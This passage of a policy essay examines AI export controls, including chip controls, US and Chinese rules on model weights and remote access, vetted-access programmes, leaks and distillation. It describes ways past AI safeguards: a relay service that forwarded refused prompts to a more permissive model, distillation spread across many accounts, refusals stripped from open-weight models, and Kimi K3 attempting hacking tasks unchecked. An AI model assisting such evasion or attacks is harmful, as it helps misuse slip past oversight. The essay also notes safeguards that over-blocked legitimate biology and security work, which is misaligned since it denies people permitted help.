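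The gap in total computing power is also wide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the Chinese supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's supply. The estimate includes rented and smuggled chips, so it measures what Chinese companies could use despite the controls.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the shortage at Chinese laboratories to both the controls and limited capital. Start-ups in most countries could not afford a hundred thousand H100s even if they were allowed to buy them. Beijing has also contributed to the shortage. Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* describes Chinese orders in 2025 for companies to stop buying Nvidia chips and for new state-funded data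 centres to use domestic ones.

China's limited computing power has not made its models proportionately worse. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. More efficient training probably explains part of why the lag is seven months rather than two years, and distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may also contribute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that a country with limited computing power can still concentrate enough of it on a few important projects, leaving less for other developers, for training several models at once and for serving customers. If so, a single impressive Chinese model is poor evidence that the controls have failed, because the shortage would affect those other uses instead.

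### Smuggling

Some controlled chips reach China illegally, but the amounts are uncertain because smuggling goes unreported. ChinaTalk judged that smuggled chips make up a non-negligible part of the Chinese supply, but that most of the supply comes from domestic companies and from computing power rented through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where AI chips have gone. Such figures can show that more chips entered a country than its known data centres hold, but not who ended up with them.

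Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips, which no version of the US export rules has allowed into China, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

The best-documented penalties involve chipmaking equipment, and they can take years to impose. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials, an American manufacturer, shipped equipment worth about $126 million to South Korea for assembly and then to a Chinese company on a US blacklist, without a licence. It agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, in February 2026 (BIS (2026)). A fine of twice the sale price should make other large companies careful, but it doesn't recover the equipment, and it is much less of a threat to a shell company that can close quickly.

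### Substitution and delay

Critics argue that the controls push China to develop what it can no longer buy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. The paper also cites a warning that Chinese manufacturers are designing American parts out of their products, which would weaken the controls over time.

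DeepSeek, the usual example, supports only part of this argument. It trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, so its success is evidence of efficiency and of a badly drawn threshold in 2022, but not evidence that China can do without American hardware. American developers can also adopt efficient methods once someone publishes them, and apply them to far more chips.

China has been slow to replace Western chips with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. David Feith, who favours strict controls, testified in June 2026 that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Software also holds Chinese chips back. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for them as bug-prone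 and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

Assessing the claim that export controls push China to replace foreign chips with its own also requires considering what would have happened without them. The Chinese government wanted an independent chip industry anyway, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips even when the US government allowed them. Selling China more chips might slow this effort somewhat by taking customers from Huawei. It would also immediately give Chinese developers more computing power, an effect that is much easier to predict.

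Supporters of the controls can accept that China will eventually catch up and still think the delay is worthwhile. RAND expects the controls to have more effect if training runs keep growing, because each generation of models requires a larger cluster and a country short of chips falls further behind. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credited the restrictions with a commanding American lead in important respects, but left open whether it would last. The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it, as it does when a developer withholds a model.

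### Misuse within and beyond the reach of chip controls

Chip controls work best against a state, or a large company working for one, that wants to train a new leading model or run one on a huge scale. The United States wrote its rules for this kind of target. Its stated concern is Chinese military modernisation, and a military can't easily hide its demand for a hundred thousand chips.

Export controls have almost no direct effect on a lone criminal or a small group. Such people use models that someone else has trained and need a few chips at most. Many of them live in countries that the controls do not cover, including the United States. The controls also do not reach small specialised systems, such as the drug-discovery program that ran on an old Mac. Even against a state, they do not restrict finished models. As Commey notes, they may hold back the models that China trains next, but a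 Chinese laboratory can still release any model it has finished.

Export controls on chips can also indirectly delay criminals' access to capable models, an effect the debate tends to neglect. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and users can remove the refusals from these models. If a chip shortage delays the next release by six months, criminals in the United States and elsewhere also wait longer for a model of that ability. The benefit disappears if an American developer publishes a comparable model first.

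Export controls mostly burden people with no harmful purpose. Alibaba and ByteDance use rented chips mainly for ordinary business. Malaysian and Brazilian companies must now apply for licences that their American-owned competitors can avoid, and a data centre that cannot trace who owns a client may lose its supplier. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers, because the new rule makes it harder for them to have advanced chips manufactured. American sellers also lose revenue, which Nvidia estimated in 2025 at about $8 billion in one quarter. However, a study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found no harm to their innovation.

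## Export controls on models and on access to them

Chip controls do not restrict a model once it is trained. To keep a finished model from being used abroad, a government has to control either the export of its weights or remote access to it. The United States has tried both, and in October 2026 China proposed controls of its own.

### The 2020 control on image software

In January 2020 BIS began to require licences for one kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images. The control covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, for this work. A program also had to meet all four of these criteria:

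1. It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples.
2. It makes the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the samples to detect the chosen object.
4. It finds the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern to that of the samples.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control was precise enough that a company could tell from its own product manual whether it applied. It was also easy to design around, since a program that met only three of the criteria could be exported anywhere without a licence.

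The 2020 control would not cover a general-purpose model that can spot missile launchers in satellite photographs, because the model wasn't designed specially for that task and may not need a user to mark any samples. The control's criteria describe how a program works, but foundation models raise concern because of what they can do. A dangerous model may have nearly the same design as a harmless one from two years earlier, so a list of design features can't distinguish them.

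### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used training compute instead. It controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Grok 4 passed it about six months later.

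The rule had three exemptions, all based on what was already public. The first covered published weights. The second covered closed models that a company had built from published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher. The third covered any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model.

The third exemption followed the logic of marginal risk, but it used training compute as the only measure of capability. If a company had published a poorly trained model that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations would have become exempt from the export controls, including newer models that were far more capable.

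The control also covered weights that foreign companies had produced abroad with chips subject to US export rules. Outside a small group of allied countries, BIS would have refused licences by default. Ellis (2025), in *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models*, gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed a US licence to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China. It is hard to see how BIS would have detected such a transfer, let alone prevented it.

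In May 2025, just as the requirements were due to start, BIS decided not to enforce the rule, so nobody had to comply (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS complained of the burden on industry, harm to American innovation and offence to countries in the rule's second tier (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*). The last complaint was mainly about chip quotas, and none of the three has much to do with whether a company should be free to send the weights of its best models abroad.

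The formal withdrawal came only in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The withdrawal left the United States with no general threshold above which a developer needs permission to export a model's weights.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law usually deals with something that moves, such as a machine, a program or a technical drawing, but a hosted model's weights can stay on a server in Virginia while a user in Toronto sends questions and receives answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that such a user gains access to a capability without possessing the technology.

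In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting someone use software on a remote server is not an export, as long as the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

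The Remote Access Security Act would change this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on dual-use exports. BIS's support for the bill makes it awkward for the government to argue that it already had this power. WilmerHale adds that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

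On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Under the letter, use of the Fable and Mythos models by any foreign person counted as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models in response.

For its legal authority, Commerce cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

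Both grounds have weaknesses. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter never identified what Fable and Mythos were necessary for. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before the word could have referred to AI chatbots. Even if the weights are technology, a user who receives only answers does not receive the weights. The second ground also concerns a short list of countries, so it gives little support to a licence requirement for a programmer in Canada.

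The government's best reply is probably the long-standing doctrine of "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it. Reddie explains that, on this reasoning, letting a foreign national use a model is like giving them controlled technical knowledge. Commerce evidently held this view, because its 26 June letter allowing selected organisations to use Mythos 5 expressly exempted them from the licence requirement for deemed exports.

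The analogy is quite good when the model's answers contain technical data that export law already restricts, but much weaker when the user wants help with a contract. An order that covered all use of a model treated both cases the same way.

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued over losing access to Fable 5, calling the loss an existential harm (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion dropped the case in early July, days after news that the government had withdrawn the order, so no judge ruled on whether remote use is an export (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion's chief executive, Arthur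 Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, and the case ended without an answer.

The chip rule of November 2026 has a somewhat stronger legal basis, because the chip leaves the United States and BIS is attaching a condition to its later use. When a model stays on an American server, BIS has no shipment to attach a condition to. But it could at least replace private letters with a public rule. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could define the technical parameters of concern in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list that it used for the image software in 2020. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

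### China's draft catalogue

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need a licence for restricted ones (CGTN (2025)). On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, counts 23 that concern AI, of which six would be prohibited and 17 restricted.

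The restricted list includes the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which is another name for weights;
- its capability is at a world-leading level.

Core technology includes the finished weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for making the model train or run faster.

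The first test uses the same figure as the abandoned US rule and would cover no models at present. The second would cover four models, by ChinaTalk's count. This is largely because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, favour mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Training a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active at a time, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. If all the weights were active, it would take about 5 × 10²⁶. Such models therefore look small under a compute test, although a developer could also avoid the size test by keeping a model just under two trillion weights.

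The third test is the vaguest. A model meets it by ranking in the world's top ten on public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, among other things. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and existing rankings often disagree. A developer could need a licence for a model one month and not the next because a competitor released a better one.

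Some of the other entries deal directly with misuse. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would only be restricted. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry justified the stricter control by the risk that non-state actors or other malicious parties could acquire such tools.

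This approach makes sense for specialised products, because defenders need to find flaws but seldom need code that hides from antivirus software. It works less well for a general model that can both find flaws and write such code, because officials would have to decide whether the prohibition applies to the whole model or only to a version adapted for attacks.

The draft takes almost the opposite position to the June order on what counts as an export. For the commerce ministry, an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A developer therefore needs no licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Installing the same model on a server abroad is an export, even if the Chinese developer owns the server and never gives anyone else the file. The ministry has, however, offered automatic licences for lower-risk cases such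 as this.

The draft is also lenient towards open-weight models. AI technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and developers wanting to publish a restricted model could get an automatic licence. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. That incentive is perverse if the aim is to keep capable models from dangerous people, but it fits the ministry's other stated aim of encouraging open-source development.

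The announcement immediately required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, a rule that applies until the new catalogue is in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to a Chinese technology news site (IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). So far, the system has collected information without visibly restricting any exports.

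The comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still described the scope of the technology controls as unsettled. On 30 November the commerce ministry announced licence requirements for advanced humanoid robots, which are separate from the draft on models (The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026)). The ministry opened the previous revision of the catalogue for comment on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) and issued the final version on 15 July. If this revision takes about as long, the final AI controls would come out around late April 2027.

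### Kimi K3 under both sets of rules

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, Moonshot hosted the model and only Moonshot held the weights, which makes K3 a convenient test case. The table assumes the 2025 US rule and the Chinese draft were both in force at the time.

| What happens | 2025 US rule | Chinese draft |
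|---|---|---|
| Moonshot answers foreign users from servers in China | No licence | No licence, because this is not an export |
| Moonshot gives the unpublished weights to a customer in Singapore | No licence, because training took less than 10²⁶ operations | Licence needed |
| Moonshot runs the unpublished weights on its own servers in Singapore | No licence, for the same reason | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
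| Moonshot publishes the weights | No licence | Licence needed, but automatic |
| Anyone downloads the published weights | Exempt | Exempt |

The US rule does not apply to K3. Its first condition is a threshold for training compute, and even the largest Chinese training runs have reached only about a fifth of it. If Moonshot had used five times as much computing power and American chips, the rule would have applied to the two transfers to Singapore. It would have stopped applying on the day K3 was published.

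The Chinese draft covers K3 because of its size, and would have given the government a say in any private sale. After K3's release, the draft would still cover the training code and unpublished checkpoints. These matter to a competitor who wants to build a similar model, but a criminal needs only the weights to misuse K3.

Those weights are useful to an attacker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government assessment of K3's hacking ability. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. K3 was also tested on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, complete control over what the program runs,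 while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 is clearly weaker than the best closed models, but anybody can download it, and neither set of rules would have prevented that.

### Piracy, encryption and the case for controlling closed weights

In 2020 Carrick Flynn, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that export controls on general AI software would fail for the same reasons as efforts to stop software piracy. Copies cost almost nothing and are identical to the original, so a single leaked copy can be enough to supply users worldwide. Software companies have strong motives to stop piracy and use good lawyers and technical locks to do so, but people still share their products illegally.

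The argument is convincing for open-weight models, and both governments in effect accepted it when they exempted published weights. The size of the files offers little protection, since anyone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download the 4-bit version of K3 in about 31 hours.

It is less convincing for closed weights. Software publishers lose control of their products because they have to give every customer a copy, and any customer can leak it. A company that sells access to a hosted model gives its customers no copy, and it has strong commercial reasons to guard the limited number of servers that hold the weights.

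Another objection is that export controls may not stop software from spreading, as happened with encryption. Until the mid-1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and for most of the decade companies could generally export it only with short keys of 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try one by one. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, had already spread abroad, and supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book, which volunteers overseas scanned back into a computer. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

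The controls also did lasting damage to the people they were meant to protect. Many servers kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some websites to use them.

Like AI models, encryption is dual use and has foreign substitutes, but it was far easier to reproduce. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a few pages of published description. A description of a leading model is much less useful without the chips, the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. Foreign companies could therefore match American encryption almost immediately, whereas the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. A control on closed weights can preserve at most about that much delay.

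It is unclear how much such a control would add, because developers already want to keep their weights secret. It would stop a developer from selling its weights to a foreign government, or from moving them to a poorly guarded data centre abroad for cheaper electricity, but it would not stop theft. It could also cover the sale of a whole company, as China's draft does. ChinaTalk connects that provision with Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had to use an investment review to undo the purchase. These benefits are narrow, but the burden would be modest because few companies hold weights of this kind.

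Controls on access have much greater drawbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning or compensation, and they advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that restrictions on open-weight models drive users from services that somebody can partly monitor to services that nobody monitors. Its evidence comes mostly from chip smuggling and from employees who use forbidden chatbots at work, so it shows that people evade restrictions but not how many would do so if a government imposed controls on models.

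A government could avoid most of this harm by requiring a licence for moving the weights but not for ordinary remote use, as the Chinese draft does. Foreign customers would keep their access, and the developer could still refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them.

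## Restricting who can use a model

Developers make most of the decisions about who may use a model, and governments step in only occasionally. A developer has five main choices.

| Release choice | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer | The developer's own staff | A model that a company uses only for its own research |
| Vetted partners | The developer and its cloud providers | People and organisations that the developer has checked | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
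| Hosted access | The developer and its cloud providers | Anyone with an account, within limits | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Weights on request | Approved applicants too | Approved applicants, and anyone to whom they pass the file | Meta's first Llama model |
| Open weights | Anyone | Anyone with enough hardware | Kimi K3 |

### Where these choices came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach it called staged release. OpenAI looked for misuse during those nine months and reported no strong evidence of any. GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to a criminal, so this is weak evidence that staging works. In August, before OpenAI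 released the full model, two computer scientists from Brown University reproduced it with about $50,000 worth of computing time.

Staged release still ends with the weights in public. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers could avoid this by keeping the model file on a server and letting people use the model there. The model is then available as a tool, but not as information that people can copy.

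Publishing only part of the information needed to use a model works badly, because any part that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users couldn't use the model at all, while others found substitute code online and had full use of it.

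Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or refuse accounts to people who plan to use it that way. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing these limits by altering the model or building their own version. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered in 2020 only to approved users, through a website and an API. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for this, so it is hard to tell how much concern about misuse influenced the decision.

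In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, described the options for releasing a model as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let more outsiders examine a model but give the developer less control over it. The gradient gives each model one position, but developers now sometimes release the same model at two levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and vetted organisations can use Mythos.

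### What a host can do

A host can check customers' identities, monitor what they do, close their accounts and change the safeguards at any time. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases from 2025 and 2026 in which Anthropic banned users whose work could have supported biological weapons. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. The plans involved genetic changes linked to airborne spread. Safety classifiers blocked the researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help. If the researcher had used an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody would have seen the messages.

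In a less encouraging case in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The request had come through an intermediary that hid which country its customers were in. It automatically sent any prompt that Claude refused to another company's more permissive model, so a refusal delayed its customers by only seconds. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network. This slowed the operator down, but it later returned with new identities and through resellers.

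Monitoring doesn't reveal intent either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic could not always distinguish weapons work from legitimate medical research and blocked the doubtful cases. The blocked users probably included some who were developing vaccines.

A host can also correct safeguards that turn out to be too strict. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60 per cent fewer harmless requests than before. This was partly because Anthropic had decided to allow the model to find software flaws, but not to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

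These controls work only if they cover all of the traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap involving Anthropic's own contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

Monitoring also requires the host to keep what customers write. Anthropic stores data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which is a problem for banks and hospitals with confidential records. The company plans to offer a system that runs automated checks on the data in storage the customer controls.

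### Vetted access for security work

A safeguard that blocks all hacking also blocks much of the work of security engineers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* deals with this by relaxing the safeguards for people it has checked. In December 2026 it had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity; for organisations, business details, multi-factor login and API keys replaced every seven days | No default limit |
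| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, writing exploits | Organisations | Evidence of earlier security work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | The Red Team security controls, managed devices with malware protection, and a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

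Anthropic aims to decide on requests for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team decisions have taken longer because of high demand. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for its clients. Anthropic can withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

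The conditions for Red Team Access are strict enough to keep out a lone criminal, but perhaps not an organised group. A small testing firm can apply with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a document such as a client reference. A patient group could assemble all of these through a front company, but it would leave behind names and business records, and Anthropic would normally have its prompts as well.

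Honest applicants can fail verification for reasons they cannot change. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists as factors an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In June OpenAI described three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for exploit development and authorised attacks. The third level requires stronger verification, and a company cannot get it just by paying.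 Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI does not let approved users extend their access to customers, a stricter rule than Anthropic's.

### Vetted access for biology

Programmes for biologists opened later. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models, because the Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Blocking these questions is a serious drawback, since most people who ask them are presumably trying to treat diseases. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

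OpenAI restricts access through two programmes. GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for the life sciences, became available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). For its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. The institution must have a way to report misconduct, controls on insiders such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

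The controls on insiders address a realistic danger. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, an institution that would pass almost any check on its legitimacy. But a three-person start-up, or a university with no staff to spare for monitoring its researchers, would struggle to meet these conditions.

### Leaks and theft

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta could not recall the copies.

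Releasing weights only on request is a fragile safeguard because a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak them. If each recipient has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent with ten recipients and about 86 per cent with a thousand. A model can leak even when few recipients have it. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer.

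Customers of a hosted model have no file to leak, so a thief must break into the servers or recruit someone who works on them. No such theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. A host can limit how fast data leaves its servers without inconveniencing customers, because answers are tiny compared with the model file. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, as much as 230 million 1,000-word answers at about 6 kilobytes each. The limit makes a theft over the network slow and easier to notice, but it doesn't stop an insider who can switch it off or walk out with a disk. Selling a model through several cloud companies, as Anthropic does, probably increases the number of systems and employees that a thief could target.

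### Distillation

Someone can copy part of a model's ability without stealing anything by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model from scratch. Distillation still requires a good base model, and the copy will usually be worse than the original.

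In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The same month Anthropic described a large, hidden effort to copy the abilities of one of its newest models, according to The Indian Express, which does not say who was responsible.

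In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere use it and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot determine how much it contributed without seeing the training data.

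A host can look for the unusual patterns of use that distillation produces and close the accounts, but a developer distilling the model can spread its questions over thousands of accounts and resellers. Safeguards on the model's answers may be more effective. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is better at general work than at hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, which would leave Moonshot few examples to copy. If so, the classifiers also protect against some misuse of the copy. This explanation is speculative, because earlier open-weight models also trailed in hacking and Moonshot may have put less effort into it.

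### Open-weight models of similar ability

The most common way around a restriction is to use another model. How well this works depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is among the best evidence on this gap. It reports tests that the British and American government institutes ran jointly in July 2026.

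ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and scores how far a model gets with each one, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. The simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has 100 million tokens to complete a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking until then.

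| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploit development | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited completely, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average attack steps reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The table overstates the difference for an ordinary criminal. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. K3 attempted everything the testers asked. Someone without vetted access might therefore get more help from K3, the weaker model.

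However, the simulated network was easier to attack than most large companies' networks. It had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in, though such systems are common.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in months by finding the older closed model that each open-weight model matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

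Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker with a fixed budget can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts.

These estimates can go out of date quickly. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its figures did not predict when open-weight models would match them. K3 had not matched them by July. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, against 33 per cent for its predecessor (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). This suggests that the lag is unlikely to be much longer than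 seven months, though one score is not enough for a new estimate.

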